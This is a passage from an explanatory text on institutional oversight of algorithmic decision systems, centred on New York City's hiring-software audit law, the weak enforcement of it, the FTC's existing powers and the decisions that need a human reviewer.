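| Outside auditor | Whatever the client or the law makes available | Weeks or months | Usually can only report | Values its reputation, but the client often pays |
| Regulator | Complaints, public records and anything it can demand | Months or years | Can investigate, fine and often order changes | Serves the public, under political and industry pressure |
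| Court or ombudsman | The evidence in cases that people bring | Usually months or years | A court can overturn decisions and award compensation; an ombudsman often only recommends | Has little stake in the system, but depends on someone complaining |
| Affected people and the press | The harm itself, and patterns once people compare experiences | At once for one case, much longer for a pattern | Can object, sue or publicise | Affected people have the most to gain but few resources; the press prefers dramatic cases |

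Managers are in the best position to oversee a system, since they can see the whole pattern of errors and stop the system within a day. They also have the most to lose by stopping it. Outside overseers are slower and see less, so they may achieve the most by making managers measure errors and act on them.

The law does not always place duties on those who control the causes of a problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address the setting in which people work. That setting includes things a provider cannot change by redesigning a screen, such as a council's quota.

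### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the requirement under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

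The audits compare groups by race and sex. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 could comply.

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as job seekers would, for the paper *Null Compliance*. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

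Neither count shows how many employers broke the law. Much tracking software is not covered by the law, and employers judge for themselves whether a tool is. The law applies if an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' work. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

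The law was meant to add an institutional check, but an employer can avoid it by claiming that a person does most of the deciding. Green found much the same weakness in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The published audits are also weak evidence of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues criticise them for missing data and for measures that do not match how employers use the tools. When a tool gives scores, for example, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply for a job, and 125 of each score above the median. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1. But if the recruiter sees only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women reach the recruiter at a quarter of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.25.

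Missing data can hide a problem too. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.84 times the men's. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.74.

Enforcement was weaker still. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP checked 32 of the published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DCWP had also not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

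An institution has a catch rate, just as a reviewer does. If all 17 problems were real, DCWP caught at most about 6% of them.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it told the city council that it had received few and preferred an "education-first approach". But when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Many rejected applicants also wouldn't know they had anything to complain about. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

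New York is a poor test of Green's full proposal, because nobody there had to approve these tools in advance, show that they were fair or test them together with recruiters. But New York does show that an audit requirement can become as much of a formality as a reviewer's signature.

DCWP has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition regulator. In October 2026 he set out a strategy based largely on enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens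 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Even with better enforcement, closing the gap in the law's scope would require changing the law or its rules.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

An auditor who reads only published documents depends on what a company chooses to publish. Some AI companies have begun to let outside assessors examine more than what they publish, which could reveal faults in internal safeguards that outsiders would otherwise miss.

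The value of an outside assessment depends on how much control the company has over it. If the company decides what the assessors may examine, it can keep them away from its weakest safeguards. If it can also cut passages from their reports, readers have to take the assessors' conclusions on trust. Some cuts are reasonable, since a detailed account of how to get round a safeguard could help someone do it.

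Invited assessors can also usually only report what they find, whereas a regulator can often order a company to change. The company can withdraw the invitation, too. And an assessor who examines a provider's models and safeguards would not discover that a benefits office had given its reviewers two minutes per file.

### Old powers and new companies

Regulators can sometimes act without a law specific to AI. In April 2024, several US agencies, including the FTC, declared in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws on discrimination, competition and consumer protection cover automated systems.

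The FTC was already examining AI companies by then. In 2023 it began to investigate whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to provide information about investments and partnerships involving AI developers and large cloud providers.

The FTC could therefore act years before the EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Unlike an invited assessor, it can also compel answers. But a demand for information is only a first step and does not establish that a company did anything wrong.

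The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertised human review its staff never carried out might be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could pursue this practice, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing. But the FTC's authority is little help when a public agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

Existing powers also depend on who holds office, so scrutiny of a system can disappear even if the software doesn't change. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had begun to apply existing law to hiring technology when she chaired it. She says the Trump administration is now attacking the rule against "disparate impact", which lets workers challenge a test that screens out one group without measuring what the job requires. That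 rule is an obvious way to challenge a biased CV ranker.

### Slow, short of staff and open to capture

New York passed its audit law in late 2021, delayed it twice and began enforcing it in July 2023. The comptroller's criticism came in December 2025, four years after the law passed. Lawsuits can add to the delay. After the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law, a judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

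DCWP checked 32 published audits in two years, or 16 a year. Suppose a better-staffed regulator had 20 inspectors who could each examine ten employers a year. If 5,000 employers used hiring software, each could expect an inspection once every 25 years.

That might still be enough to make employers comply, depending on the size of the fine and how many violations inspectors catch. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. An employer has a 4% chance of inspection each year. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected fine is 2% of $547,500, or about $11,000. If complying costs $20,000 a year, an employer would save money by ignoring the law. If inspectors caught every violation, the expected fine would be about $22,000, and complying would be cheaper. Better training could therefore achieve as much as doubling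 the number of inspectors.

Simple changes to the law could also save staff time. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and organising New York's audits, partly because the city keeps no public register of them. If employers had to file their audits in one place, a regulator could spend those hours reading them. The law could also require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses hiring software, so that a regulator wouldn't have to guess whether an employer with no audit uses it.

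Green's scheme addresses the shortage differently by requiring the agency that wants the algorithm to produce the evidence, so officials do not have to look for faults afterwards. Someone still has to read that evidence critically, and a city council that received 50 long technical reports a year might approve them as routinely as a tired reviewer approves files.

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve those it is supposed to check. New York requires auditors to have no financial interest in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to pick favourable data. Industry lobbying also helped shape the law's definition of a hiring tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. A regulator could weaken auditors' ties to employers by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on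 all employers.

New York also offers some evidence for institutionalised distrust. Employers' auditors checked the software, DCWP checked the auditors, and the comptroller checked DCWP. The auditors and DCWP did their checks poorly, but the comptroller exposed DCWP's failings because the comptroller works for the state and had no reason to protect a city department. Self-reporting removes this independence, and the city relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

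### What has to stay with a reviewer

Institutional oversight does not help a person whose rent is due on Friday. Even a perfect regulator would take weeks to investigate, and New York's law does not let rejected applicants sue under it. Green himself does not want algorithms to run without human oversight.

Some oversight therefore has to stay with someone who can read the file and change the result. The clearest case is a decision that would do serious harm before anyone could reverse it, such as an arrest, an eviction or a missile strike. A reviewer can delay the decision while she checks it. A court can award compensation later, but money is a poor substitute for a home and cannot help someone who has been killed.

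A case also needs a reviewer when the data lack relevant facts that only the claimant can supply. Decisions that depend on judging a person's circumstances need one too, and Green would keep humans in charge of them even if the algorithm were trustworthy. Anyone who objects to a decision needs an answer from a person with the power to change it.

A reviewer sees too few cases to find a disparity between age groups, and she lacks the authority to decide whether a method is lawful or to certify that software is accurate enough to use. Her employer should do that work before giving her cases to review, and a regulator should be able to demand the results.

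She can still start that work by reporting what she notices. For example, she restores one man's housing benefit the same day and tells her manager that the council's software may be adding old wages to new ones. The manager can then stop the affected refusals and search for earlier victims, and an outside body can check whether he did.
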